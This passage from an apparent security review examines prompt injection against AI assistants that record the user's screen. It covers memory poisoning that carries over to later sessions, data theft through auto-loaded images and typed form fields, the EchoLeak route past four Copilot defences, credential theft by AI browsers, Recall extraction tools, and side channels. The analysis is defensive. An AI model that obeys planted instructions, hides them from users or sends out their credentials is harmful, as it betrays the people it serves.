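In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tracked planted instructions through sequences of up to 60 sessions. They added one hostile passage to something the agent read, usually in the first session, and then gave the agent ordinary tasks such as banking and travel booking. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna with each of five memory systems. The table shows the share of runs in which the instruction affected at least one later session.

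| Memory system | Simple attack | Optimised attack | Memory already full of harmless history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 30% | 13% |
| Letta | 17% | 51% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% | 22% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% | 45% |

The last column isn't directly comparable with the others because it comes from longer runs with more varied tasks. But a full memory lowered the share of later tasks affected in every system, to 5.3% at most, because the planted text had to compete with about 50 earlier conversations. Computer History would provide far more competition, since one summary every ten minutes would produce about 1,000 files in a month of eight-hour working days.

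Letta keeps a small core memory that it includes in every session. In runs that began with an empty memory, the planted instruction still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, while in the other four systems the effect faded with time. But when Letta already had a long history, the instruction rarely reached the core memory and never affected a later task.

Codex similarly uses a background agent to merge memories from past sessions into a few files (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex Built-In Memory Deep Dive*). One of these, a short summary, goes into the standing instructions of later sessions (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Memories*). If a planted line moved from a screen summary into that file, later sessions would load it even without a related request. The merging agent has no network access, so it can't send data anywhere, but an attacker who wants a lasting memory only needs the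 agent to write the planted line to the file.

Dash and colleagues' results also suggest that automatic loading is dangerous. Hermes loads its stored memory at the start of each session, and it acted on 65% of the planted memories it had saved. OpenClaw has to search its memory with a tool, and it acted on 17%. The agents differ in other ways too, so loading may not explain the whole gap.

Even if Computer History's summariser drops a hostile sentence, that sentence might still reach the assistant while the raw interaction events are stored. IT Brief New Zealand also reports that a later chat can include some of those events as well as the summaries.

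### Edited files and saved automations

A program on the user's computer could write directly to the memory files without using the screen. OpenAI told Chronicle users that they could edit these files and that other programs could access them. It didn't say that other programs could change them, but a program running under a user's account can normally edit the plain text files that the user can edit. Computer History's unencrypted summaries appear to have the same weakness.

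An attacker who can already run a program on a Mac could still gain from editing the assistant's memory files. The assistant may have permissions that the program lacks, such as access to other apps' windows, and the edited files could lead it to use those permissions for the attacker. Current models also seem vulnerable to such edits. Vaughan (2026) describes an experiment on injected memory files, with ten trials per setup, in which no model resisted all three types of attack.

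The other way an injection can persist is through a saved automation, which the user may unknowingly help create. When Computer History detects a repeated workflow, it suggests turning it into a skill, a set of steps that Codex can run again (Vaughan, *Computer History*). Suppose someone orders soup ingredients from the same recipe page every Friday and, without much thought, includes the turnip that the page lists. A skill built from that activity would keep ordering turnips even if the page disappeared. If the page were a software installation guide instead, the extra step could be a download from the attacker's website.

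The user has to accept the suggestion, which is a real check if they read the steps. Codex's merging agent also writes skills from past sessions, and Vaughan's account of it mentions no approval step.

Dash and colleagues tested this route on Hermes, which writes its own skills after completing a task. The attacker's step ended up in a saved skill in 58% of cases, and Hermes followed 62% of those saved steps in a later session, so the full attack succeeded about 36% of the time. Hermes also revises its skills as it uses them. It treats a step that runs without an error as having worked, so a harmful step can become more established with each use.

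### Reports from outside the laboratory

There is less evidence that criminals or companies plant memories in practice. Dash and colleagues refer to real-world incidents involving Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, but the Gemini case comes from Rehberger and the Bedrock case from Unit 42, so these may be researchers' demonstrations. The best sign of commercial use is a February 2026 report by Microsoft's security team, *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, on the rise of what it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Pulipaka and colleagues cite it as evidence that planted recommendations are a practical attack.

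None of these cases involves a memory built from the screen. A limited search found no public demonstration of a delayed injection against Chronicle or Computer History. Both products are recent, and Chronicle had few users, so the lack of a demonstration is weak evidence that such an attack would fail.

### Controls for a user who suspects nothing

Users can read the assistant's memories, delete them, wait for them to expire or switch memory off. Victims of a delayed injection usually don't suspect a problem, which makes most of these controls much less useful to them.

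Reading the files is the least realistic option. In 2024, when ChatGPT's memories were short notes, Rehberger recommended reviewing them regularly. *Dreaming V3 and the Codex CLI Memory Stack* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that one Chronicle user found 572 background summaries after an overnight run. Even a patient reader could miss a planted preference that sounded plausible.

To delete a single false entry, a user has to know which one it is. A user who doesn't know can clear the whole history, which Help Net Security reports that Computer History allows, but this deletes the useful entries too. Copies of a false entry can also remain after the original is deleted. In MemoryDojo's optimised attack on A-MEM, 13% of the sessions that retrieved planted content retrieved only later copies, so deleting the original would not have protected them. OpenAI likewise warns that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily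 delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it.

Retention limits work without the user's knowledge, but the short ones cover only the raw record, not the summaries. Codex can also drop memories from past sessions that have gone unused for a set period. This would eventually remove a planted memory that Codex never uses, but it would do little about one that Codex uses often, because Codex prioritizes the memories it uses most.

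Switching memory off for a thread protects an unsuspecting user, since r falls to zero whatever the files contain. But the user has to remember to do it, and loses the benefit of memory in that thread. It probably makes most sense before a task such as paying a bill.

Codex also has a setting that keeps threads with web searches or outside tools from producing memories, which blocks some planted text without relying on anyone to notice it. OpenAI's documentation doesn't specify whether text captured from the screen counts as outside content. If it doesn't, text from a hostile web page could still enter memory when a user views the page, even with the setting on.

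## How data leaves the machine, and what has happened so far

An injection that makes an assistant misbehave doesn't by itself give the attacker any of the user's data. The data also has to get from the user's computer, or the AI company's servers, to somewhere the attacker can read it. Many of the fixes companies have made block this last step but leave the injection possible.

### The lethal trifecta

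In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an injection: the assistant has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker can influence, and it can communicate with the outside world. If the soup recipe contains a request for the user's bank balance, an assistant that meets only the first two conditions might look up the balance, but it could reveal it only to the user.

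A screen recorder meets the first two conditions by design. A useful record of someone's working day contains private data, and the same screen shows emails, adverts and web pages that other people wrote. Whether an injection can end in theft therefore depends mostly on the third condition.

Recall's April 2025 version doesn't meet it, because no agent acts on the snapshots. The Codex agent that merges memories has no network access, so it can't send anything out either. The danger comes later, when the record enters a conversation with an assistant that can open web pages or send messages. The earlier formula for a delayed injection then needs a fourth factor:

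w × r × u × e,

where e is the chance that the data gets out once the agent tries to send it. With no exit at all, e is zero and the theft fails, however gullible the model is. But an attacker can choose among the exits, so e is roughly as high as the easiest one allows, and closing three exits out of four may achieve little.

Willison thinks there are almost limitless ways for data to leave. He lists 17 products in which researchers had found this kind of data theft by June 2025, and says the companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data could take.

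### An image that loads itself

AI assistants often format their replies in Markdown, a notation that can include a picture by giving its web address. To display the picture, the app requests it from that address, and the server receives any extra text the address contains. If an injection gets the model to write a password into the address of a picture on the attacker's server, the app sends the attacker the password when it tries to load the picture. The user might see only a broken image.

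OpenAI's Codex desktop app for the Mac could leak data through images it loaded automatically. According to MITRE's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, *CVE-2026-14898* (2026), an attacker could plant an instruction in something Codex would process, such as the output of a connected tool. The model would then write a reply containing an image address with sensitive data in it, and the app would fetch the image without a click. The attacker could get API keys, source code, data from connected tools and other information available in the session.

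Two researchers independently reported the flaw. OpenAI fixed it in version 26.527.31326 by no longer loading remote images from Markdown. NVD's *CVE-2026-14898 Detail* (2026), the US government's entry, gives the publication date as 6 July 2026. Both it and MITRE's entry say there is no known exploitation.

Neither entry mentions Chronicle, but Chronicle began feeding screen memories to Codex on the Mac in April 2026, and the version number of the fix looks like a date in late May. For several weeks, a Codex session could probably have held memories of the user's screen while the app could still leak data through image addresses. A 700-word summary is about 4,500 characters, which would fit into three image addresses of 2,000 characters each. This is an inference from the dates and the design, and nobody has reported such an attack.

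OpenAI had already blocked a similar way for data to leave its ChatGPT app for the Mac after Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT's memory, but that fix evidently didn't protect the company's next app.

### An email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak, an attack that the company Aim Security discovered in January 2025, used the same route to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, despite several defences. Copilot answers questions using a worker's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack, which starts with an ordinary-looking email to an employee. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material, follows the email's instructions, and puts the most sensitive details it can find into an image address.

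The email had to get past four obstacles:

| Obstacle | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for injections | The email read like a request to a human employee |
| A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's replies | Markdown has a second way of writing links, which the filter missed |
| The need for a user to click | The reply contained an image, which the app loaded automatically |
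| A list of approved sites for loading images | The request went to a Microsoft Teams service on the list, which then contacted the attacker's server |

The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the reply gave the employee no sign that an outsider had influenced it.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its servers in May 2025, before the details became public that June, and customers didn't have to do anything. It found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and its score in the US government's database is 7.5. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gave the Codex flaw 6.5. Part of the gap arises because CISA scored the Codex attack as needing some action by the user, while EchoLeak was scored as needing none. In both cases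 the user only has to be using the assistant, so the scores are a poor guide to which flaw was worse.

EchoLeak worked only if the employee asked something that made Copilot retrieve the attacker's email. A continuous recorder needs no such question because it reads an email as soon as it appears on the screen. But the model that writes the summaries has no chat window to load images in, so the instruction would still have to carry over into a later conversation.

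A similar attack, ShadowLeak, needed no window. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes how hidden text in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which was connected to the user's Gmail, find data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have no trace of it. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated tests.

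### Text typed into a hostile page

OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on the user's behalf, as a research preview in early 2025. It required confirmation before many risky actions, so Rehberger looked for an action that didn't require it. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*, he reports that submitting a form often triggered a confirmation but typing hardly ever did. He then built a web page that immediately sent every typed character to his server.

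He put the injection in an issue on GitHub, a code-sharing site where strangers can report problems with most projects. When he asked Operator to look at the issue, it followed a link to his page, which the issue presented as a tool. It then went to the settings page of an account the user was logged in to, copied the private email address and typed it into his page. The attack also worked on other sites, including Booking.com, where it exposed the user's home address and phone number.

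Operator had three kinds of check. It sometimes told the user to watch what it was doing, sometimes asked a question in the chat, and sometimes stopped until the user pressed a button to resume. The third kind came after a noticeable pause, sometimes of 20 seconds or more, and usually gave only a generic warning that a website might contain conflicting instructions, which did not identify the website.

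Rehberger sent OpenAI his demonstrations about three weeks before publishing. They worked quite reliably for roughly the first two weeks and then stopped. OpenAI didn't explain what it had changed, and Rehberger expected that other ways past the checks remained. He thought the checks mostly detected dangerous actions at the last moment and did not prevent the injection.

It is difficult to stop a browser agent from leaking data by typing it into web pages, because filling in forms is much of what people want the agent to do. Preventing it from typing the user's address into a hostile page would also prevent it from completing a shop's delivery form, unless some other safeguard can distinguish the two pages.

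### Credentials taken through AI browsers

In June 2026, the security company LayerX published an attack called BioShocking on six AI browsers and browser extensions. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a web page with a puzzle that rewards wrong answers, such as two plus two equals five. Once the agent was acting as if the usual rules didn't apply, instructions on the page directed it to fetch a code from another page. That page redirected it to the user's work GitHub account. There the agent copied SSH credentials, which give access to other computers, and sent them to the attacker.

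In a test by LayerX, all six agents stole credentials, and none flagged the theft as a violation of its rules. The credentials were in a harmless text file that LayerX had made for the test, but a real attacker could have sent the agents to any site where the user was logged in.

LayerX had reported the problem to the companies between October 2025 and January 2026, according to The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords*. OpenAI fixed it in its Atlas browser. Anthropic tried to fix it in its Claude extension for Chrome, but LayerX says the fix failed. Perplexity closed the report on its Comet browser without acting, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma didn't reply. At least five months after the last report, one of the six products had a fix that LayerX accepted. This account comes from LayerX, which sells browser security.

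### Stealing the record without an injection

A thief can also copy the assistant's stored record of the user's screen directly. This requires malware on the user's computer but no prompt injection. The malware can send the data itself, so the theft works even if the assistant has no way to send data out. Microsoft's Recall has been the main test case.

*TotalRecall* (Brinkmann, 2024) reports that the version of Recall Microsoft previewed in mid-2024 was on by default on supported PCs, and that users could turn it off only after the initial setup. Recall's database was unencrypted, and the security researcher Alexander Hagenah released a free tool, also called TotalRecall, that could search all of it. Microsoft postponed the launch in June 2024.

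Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes the redesign, which made Recall optional. Recall now decrypts and processes snapshots inside an enclave, a protected area of memory that even an administrator's programs can't read. The computer's security chip protects the encryption keys, and the Windows Hello authorisation expires after a while. A filter, on by default, tries to keep out passwords, card numbers and national ID numbers. Microsoft's attack team and an outside company tested the design.

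Microsoft said the sign-in and time limit would restrict malware that tried to "ride along" with a signed-in user. In the same post, the company said the program that displays the snapshots runs outside the enclave and is treated as untrusted.

Microsoft released the new version in April 2025, and early tests found improvements and some gaps. Pixel Envy's *Microsoft Is Bringing Recall Back to Windows* reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont found better security but still no way for an app to opt out of being recorded. Chipp.in reports that The Register tested the filter and called it "good, but not good enough" because a tester could get Recall to save sensitive data with a little trickery.

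In 2026, Hagenah returned with a tool called TotalRecall Reloaded. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* explains that he targeted the program that draws Recall's timeline, which receives the snapshots after the enclave has decrypted them. He did not attack the encryption or the enclave, both of which he praised. Another program running under the same user account can insert code into the timeline program without administrator rights and collect everything Recall has stored.

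The tool still needs the user to sign in, so it can wait for the user to open Recall or bring up the genuine Windows sign-in prompt itself. Windows Central's *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not* reports that the tool can keep receiving data long after the user has stopped using Recall. Even without a sign-in, it can take the most recent snapshots and some information about the database, or delete the whole record. Beaumont, who had separately reached a similar conclusion, says in CSO Online's *Microsoft’s Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction* (2026) that an ordinary program could read the database and that no security software raised an alert.

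Hagenah reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March 2026 and included his source code. Microsoft closed the case on 3 April, saying that the behaviour fell within Recall's documented design. David Weston, a vice president at Microsoft Security, told The Verge that the tool did not bypass a security boundary and that the time limit and restrictions on repeated queries limit the damage. PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* reprints his statement. Tech Brew's *Is it time to recall Windows 11?* (2026) adds that Windows deliberately lets programs interact, which antivirus software depends on, and that no fix appeared to be coming.

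Each side has a point. Microsoft said in 2024 that the display program was untrusted, and malware running under a user's account can do plenty of harm on any Windows PC. It can take its own screenshots, for example, but only from the day it arrives, whereas Recall may hold months of earlier activity. Microsoft also told users that its design would restrict malware that rode along with a sign-in, and Hagenah's tool rides along in this way. A user who relied on the 2024 post would probably have expected more protection than they got.

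Hagenah says stronger protection for the display program would block his technique fairly easily. A lasting fix would take more work because it would have to keep decrypted snapshots inside a protected process even while they are displayed. Windows Central reports that Microsoft had put Recall under review earlier in 2026. Huculak (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* that by October, Microsoft was also testing Project Pantheon, a memory app that saves only what the user selects.

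Recall's record is still harder to steal than Computer History's unencrypted summaries, because malware has to wait for the user to sign in before it can copy everything.

### Demonstrations, disclosed flaws and crimes

The table separates attacks that researchers demonstrated from vulnerabilities that the vendor acknowledged and that appear in the public catalogue. EchoLeak has the second label even though researchers demonstrated it too, so that label reflects the vendor's response more than the attack itself.

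| Case | What could leave | Evidence | Fixed? | Use by criminals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Emails and internal files | Disclosed vulnerability | Yes | None known |
| Codex for Mac, 2026 | Keys, code and data from tools | Disclosed vulnerability | Yes | None known |
| Operator, 2025 | Personal details from logged-in accounts | Laboratory demonstration | The published attack stopped working | None reported |
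| Six AI browsers, 2026 | SSH credentials | Laboratory demonstration | In Atlas only, as of June 2026 | None reported |
| Recall preview, 2024 | The whole record | Laboratory demonstration | Yes, by redesign | None reported |
| Recall, 2026 | The whole record, after a sign-in | Laboratory demonstration | No; Microsoft says it is not a vulnerability | None reported |

The last column is mildly reassuring. Researchers found these problems first, and Microsoft fixed EchoLeak before anyone published the details. Criminals may have little need for such attacks while ordinary data-stealing malware works. Khodayari and colleagues also found very few injections on the public web meant to extract secrets.

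Victims would have trouble noticing this kind of theft, so the absence of known cases is less reassuring than it would be for burglary, which victims usually notice. EchoLeak left at most a broken image, and ShadowLeak's request never passed through the user's computer.

### How well exit controls work

Blocking remote images is the most dependable of the common controls because it works without having to recognise an attack. Even a model that follows every injected instruction can't leak data through an image that the app doesn't load. OpenAI's fix for Codex works this way, and its main drawback is that replies can't show images from the web. A list of approved sites is less restrictive, but every service on the list has to be secure. EchoLeak got through because one approved service would contact other sites on request.

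Blocking images also doesn't stop data from leaving by other routes. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes how the company PromptArmor showed that a poisoned web page could make Google's coding tool Antigravity collect credentials and send them out by opening a malicious site in its own browser. The Comet attack described earlier used a similar route.

Link checks have a worse record because they have to recognise every form a dangerous link can take. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot from February 2024, in which an injection gathered data from the inbox and hid it as invisible characters in a link that the user had to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July, but six months later Aim Security found another way to get a link past Copilot's filter. Amazon had a similar problem with its business assistant Q and stopped displaying links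 altogether, a cruder fix with fewer ways to fail.

Software can ask the user to confirm any action that could send data off the machine, including typing and sending messages. This protection fails when the software asks at the wrong moment, as Operator did, or when the question tells the user too little. It can also fail because the software doesn't check who answered. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports Manifold Security's finding that the Claude extension for Chrome waited for a click before running certain built-in tasks but did not check that the click came from a person. Another extension could forge the click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. If the user had switched on "Act without asking", this happened silently.

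People also get used to approving frequent prompts. Suppose an assistant asks for confirmation 10,000 times a year (40 times a day on 250 days). At the earlier illustrative rate of 0.01 hijacks per user per year, and with one prompt per hijack, only one prompt in a million would be malicious. Few people would keep reading the prompts carefully. Products are also moving away from asking about every action. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Anthropic has made auto mode, which replaces much of that approval, the default for most individual and team plans of its coding agent Claude Code.

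LayerX recommends asking the user before an agent reads from a logged-in account. This would have interrupted LayerX's own attack and probably Rehberger's, but it does little for a screen recorder, which already captured the account page when the user looked at it. It is more useful to ask just before anything leaves the machine, and to show the exact text and destination. This works for a short message to a stranger, but less well for a long attachment or a web address in which the stolen data looks like random characters.

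Some ways of sending data out also have to stay available because people use them. Codex sent the MacStories reviewer's draft to a colleague, and an attacker could inject an instruction to repeat those steps with a different file and recipient. A rule that blocked those steps would also have blocked the reviewer's request.

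## What research on side channels and ambient sensing shows

Most of the thefts described so far started with data the user had agreed to let an assistant read. But outsiders could recover a screen's contents without permission long before AI assistants existed, and hidden commands were reaching voice assistants years before screen-reading assistants appeared. This older research covers three things that are easy to confuse.

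A side channel is a physical or timing effect, such as radio waves from a monitor cable, that reveals information a system was not designed to output. In authorised capture, the system provides information by design and with someone's permission, as when a Mac gives Computer History the text in a window. In sensor injection, an outsider sends a signal into a microphone, camera or other sensor, and the system treats it as a command.

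Suppose a soup recipe is open on a laptop in a kitchen. A neighbour who reconstructs the page from the radio waves the laptop emits is using a side channel, while an assistant that takes a screenshot of the page is using authorised capture. If a voice on the radio makes a smart speaker order turnips, that is sensor injection.

| | Direction | Did the user agree? | Typical fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side channel | Data goes out | No | Shield or redesign the part that leaks |
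| Authorised capture | Data goes out | Yes | Capture less |
| Sensor injection | A command comes in | No | Check who sent the command, or limit what it can do |

Fixes for one row don't work well for the others. For example, shielding the laptop's cables doesn't stop an assistant from getting screenshots through the operating system. Indirect prompt injection on a screen is closest to sensor injection, with the screenshot in place of the microphone.

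### Reading a monitor by radio

*Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* (1985), by the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck, is the best-known early demonstration of a display side channel. Monitors at the time drew the picture line by line with an electron beam and amplified the video signal to several hundred volts to control the beam. The amplified signal leaked out as radio waves that closely resembled a television broadcast, so an ordinary television could display the picture.

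The leaked signal lacked the timing pulses that tell a television where each line and each picture begins, so the image drifted across the screen. Van Eck generated the pulses himself. The two frequencies are related by

f_line = k × f_picture,

where k is the number of lines on the screen, so he needed only one adjustable oscillator and a circuit that divided its frequency by k. The parts cost about $15.

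Wim van Eck used radio emissions from monitors to get a clear picture of their screens at about 50 metres for plastic cases and 10 metres for metal ones. He estimated that a better antenna and better frequencies would extend these distances to about 1 kilometre and 200 metres. None of the monitors exceeded the proposed limits on radio interference. In February 1985, he and the BBC tried the method in London from a van with a ten-metre mast. Many people watched, but nobody asked what they were doing. The Dutch radio authority had also received complaints from people whose televisions were picking up a nearby travel agency's screens.

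Modern cables are harder to read. HDMI, a common standard for monitor cables, sends each bit over a pair of wires with opposite voltages. If the wires matched perfectly, their signals would cancel:

x⁺(t) + x⁻(t) = constant.

In practice, the signal on one wire lags slightly behind the signal on the other, which leaves a small pulse whenever the signal changes. In *Deep-TEMPEST*, Fernández, Martínez and colleagues (2024) picked up these pulses with an antenna near the cable and a software-defined radio, a general-purpose receiver that relies on a computer for most of the processing.

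The researchers' radio took at most 50 million samples a second, while a full-HD screen sends about 148 million pixels a second. Each sample therefore mixes dozens of bits, and nobody can recover the original bits exactly. The researchers trained a neural network on pairs of screen images and captured signals to infer which screen image most plausibly produced a given signal.

On real captures, an existing program got 92% of characters wrong, as measured by character-recognition software. The network got 35% wrong, or 30% when the researchers first trained it on simulated signals. It did worse at a screen resolution it had not trained on, getting half the characters wrong in the researchers' example.

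Fernández and colleagues point out that a person can fill in most of the missing text from context. This works for an email but not for a random password. If each character independently has a 30% chance of being wrong, the chance of getting a 12-character password right is 0.7¹², or about 1.4%, although repeated captures would presumably raise it.

These attacks require someone to put an antenna near one particular target. An older review, *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays*, found few published cases in which an attacker had gained anything practical from this kind of leak.

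### Pixnapping

Pixnapping, which researchers published in October 2025, is an attack by one Android app on another. According to Kaspersky's *Pixnapping vulnerability*, the malicious app needs no permissions.

The malicious app has Android open the target app, which any app may do. It then lays semi-transparent windows over the target to isolate one pixel, and has Android blur the result. The time the graphics chip takes to draw each frame depends slightly on the pixel's colour, so timing the frames reveals whether the pixel is white. The app then repeats the process for the next pixel. In *Hackers can steal 2FA codes and private messages from Android phones*, lead researcher Alan Linghao Wang compares this to the app taking a screenshot it should not have access to.

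The researchers' main target was Google Authenticator, which displays a new six-digit login code every 30 seconds. They needed only four well-chosen pixels to tell the digits apart in Google's font. According to unwire.hk (2025), they recovered the full code in 29% to 73% of trials, depending on the phone, and took under 30 seconds on average. They tested the Google Pixel 6 to 9 and the Samsung Galaxy S25, running Android 13 to 16. The attack also recovered private messages from Signal, even though Signal has a setting that blocks ordinary screenshots.

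Pixnapping is slow, which explains why the researchers chose such a small target. Particle.news' *Researchers Unveil 'Pixnapping' Android Attack That Steals On‑Screen Data in Seconds*, a machine-written summary, gives a rate of 0.6 to 2.1 pixels per second for larger areas. At that rate, the 24 pixels of a login code would take 11 to 40 seconds, and a whole phone screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels would take two to seven weeks.

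The patch history is untidy:

- In February 2025, the researchers reported the flaw to Google, which rated it high severity, according to ITPro's *This new Android attack could let hackers swipe 2FA codes*.
- In September, Google released a patch that it called partial. The researchers then found that they could get around it by changing the attack's timing.
- In October, Google promised a second patch in its December bulletin and said it had seen no sign of criminals using the attack, as The Hacker News' *Pixnapping Android Flaw* (2025) reports.
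- Google (2025) published that bulletin on 1 December and revised it until March 2026, but it doesn't list the flaw's catalogue number, CVE-2025-48561. The fix may have gone out under another number or in another update.

Other devices have similar leaks. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes an attack on Intel and AMD processors that let a web page read another site's pixels in Chrome at 1 to 3 pixels per second. *EXAM* (2025) demonstrates a related attack on Apple's M-series chips, though only when no other apps were running in the background.

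### What an assistant gets openly

An attacker who can steer an assistant with permission to capture the screen doesn't need a side channel, because the assistant immediately receives what Pixnapping would need weeks to recover. Computer History even receives the words as text, with no wrong characters and with the app's name attached.

Google treated Pixnapping as a serious flaw because an app was reading the screen without permission. An assistant that reads the same pixels has the user's permission, so its access isn't a flaw, but a successful injection in effect extends that permission to a stranger. Patching Android or shielding a cable can't prevent this.

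As in Pixnapping, an attacker needs very little of the screen. The login code was worth stealing even though it took up a tiny part of the display and lasted 30 seconds. A recorder that saves a picture every few seconds will probably catch a code like that whenever one appears, and may keep the picture for months after the code expires. The code is harmless by then, but a password or an API key that appeared just as briefly may still work.

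### Commands that arrive through the air

In April 2017, Burger King broadcast a 15-second television advert in which an actor said "OK Google" and asked what a Whopper burger was. Google Home speakers in viewers' homes began reading out the Wikipedia article on the Whopper. Pranksters then edited the article, which let them control what the speakers said. Within hours, Google stopped its speakers from responding to the advert, but Burger King got around the block with new versions.

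Everyone in the room could hear this command, so it exploited only the authority gap, like a visible comment on a web page. Later that year, *DolphinAttack* (2017) added a perception gap by making the command inaudible. The attack worked on six voice assistants, including Siri, Alexa and Google Now. It got Siri to start a FaceTime call, switched a phone to airplane mode through Google Now, and manipulated the navigation system in an Audi.

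DolphinAttack relies on an imperfection in microphones. Let m(t) be the recorded command. The attacker uses it to vary the strength of a tone whose frequency f is above 20 kHz, too high for people to hear:

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) cos(2πft).

A perfect microphone would pass on only ultrasound, which the device would filter out. Real microphones also produce a small amount of the signal squared, and

s² = ½(1 + m)² + ½(1 + m)² cos(4πft).

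The filter removes the last part because its frequency is even higher. The first part equals ½ + m + ½m², which contains the original command m at a normal speaking frequency. The assistant therefore receives a voice command that people in the room could not hear.

The range is short; *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023) gives the longest distance as about 175 centimetres. Lasers work from much farther away. In *Light Commands* (2020), researchers varied the brightness of a laser to match a recorded command and aimed it at a device's microphone, which responded to the light as if it were sound. They reached devices more than 100 metres away, through closed windows, and used the assistants to attack connected locks and cars.

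### Why voice checks and confirmations helped only in part

Speaker recognition, in which the assistant checks whether a command sounds like its owner, is only a partial defence. It would probably have stopped the actor in Burger King's advert on any speaker that required a match. But people want a kitchen speaker to answer their guests, and voice matching has often covered only the wake phrase. An attacker with a recording or good imitation of the owner saying that phrase could then add any command. The check also doesn't detect how the voice arrived, so an attacker can use a laser to transmit a copy of the owner's voice.

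Asking for confirmation has a different weakness, because the question and answer usually use the same audio channel as the attack. If a smart speaker asks "Are you sure?", the attacker can answer "yes" by ultrasound. The owner might hear the question, but *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes attackers carrying on such exchanges while the assistant's replies play at low volume. A spoken PIN gives better protection unless someone overhears it.

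Attackers can also fake a user's confirmation in screen-reading assistants, as the forged clicks in the Claude extension for Chrome showed. Confirmation protects the user much better if it has to come through something the attacker can't reach, such as a fingerprint reader.

Speaker recognition has no real counterpart on a screen. A voice carries at least some evidence of who is talking, but a sentence in a screenshot looks the same whoever typed it. Distance doesn't protect a screen either, because an attacker can send an email from anywhere, whereas DolphinAttack required a transmitter within two metres of the victim.

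Some ways of detecting attacks on voice assistants also apply to assistants that read screens. The 2023 survey of voice assistants describes a detector called EarArray, which caught 99% of inaudible commands by using the fact that ultrasound fades faster than audible sound. This works because people have no ordinary reason to speak to a phone in ultrasound. Faint text and altered pixels are similarly suspicious on a screen, but an instruction in an ordinary comment, like the spoken command in Burger King's advert, has nothing physically unusual to detect.

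### Giving an app a result instead of the picture

While some researchers attacked sensors, others questioned whether apps needed the raw feed at all. Two designs from 2013 applied the principle of least privilege, which says that a program should get only the access it needs, to cameras. Microsoft's Kinect, a camera for the Xbox games console, was in millions of living rooms at the time.

In *Enabling Fine-Grained Permissions for Augmented Reality Applications With Recognizers*, Jana, Molnar and colleagues proposed that the operating system analyze the video and send each app only what the analysis detects. Each recognizer is a part of the system that detects one kind of object. A dancing game, for example, might subscribe to the skeleton recognizer and receive the positions of the player's joints, but no image of the player's face or of a medicine bottle on the table.

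A study of 87 Kinect apps found that four recognizers would be enough for almost 90% of them. None of the apps needed continuous raw video, and only three needed sound beyond voice commands. The protection had almost no effect on speed, and a test app ran at about 30 frames per second with or without it.

A recognizer's mistakes can leak data. If it mistakes a whiteboard for a face, the app may receive a picture of the whiteboard. A standard face detector had a false positive rate of 10.6% on photographs of ordinary objects. Blurring the images first cut this to 6%, but raised an eye detector's rate from 35% to 83%. People also misjudged what they were agreeing to. After watching a preview of what an app with the skeleton recognizer would receive, 80% of 152 people understood that it could see their body position, but only 47% realised that it could track their hands.

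The other 2013 design, described in *A Scanner Darkly* by Jana, Narayanan and Shmatikov, worked with existing apps. Many of these used a free software library called OpenCV for difficult image processing. The system, called Darkly, sat between the apps and the library and gave each app a token in place of the picture. The app could pass the token back to the library with a request, such as to find the edges, but couldn't use it to see the picture. If an app needed some detail of the image, Darkly released a simplified version, such as a rough outline, and the user could turn a dial to make it rougher.

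Of 20 apps, 18 ran on Darkly without changes, and 11 worked exactly as before even at the strictest setting. A QR code reader was the worst affected and worked only at the loosest setting. In a wider survey of 77 projects that used OpenCV, 54 never accessed the raw pixels.

For the few apps that had to run their own code on the picture, Darkly ran the code in a sealed environment and let it return only one 32-bit number at a time. Such a number can hold very little of a photograph, but a six-digit login code needs only 20 bits. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't fully prevent outlines from revealing things like gestures.

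### Objects that state their own rules

*World-Driven Access Control for Continuous Sensing* (Roesner, Molnar and colleagues, 2014) addressed cameras that run all day, such as those in smart glasses. People don't want to answer a permission prompt every time they enter a room, so the paper proposed setting permissions through signals in the surroundings. A bathroom door might carry a QR code that means "no video", or a person might wear one to be removed from the picture. A trusted part of the operating system reads these signals and edits the feed before any app receives it.

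The researchers wrote each rule in under 150 lines of code and tested the rules on recordings of realistic scenes.

| Signal and rule | When the rule took effect | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| QR code on a bathroom door, block video | Immediately | None |
| Bluetooth transmitter in a bathroom, block video | 2.1 seconds early | Ended 7.8 seconds late |
| QR code on a person, remove them from video | 13.5 seconds late | Missed 88 later frames |
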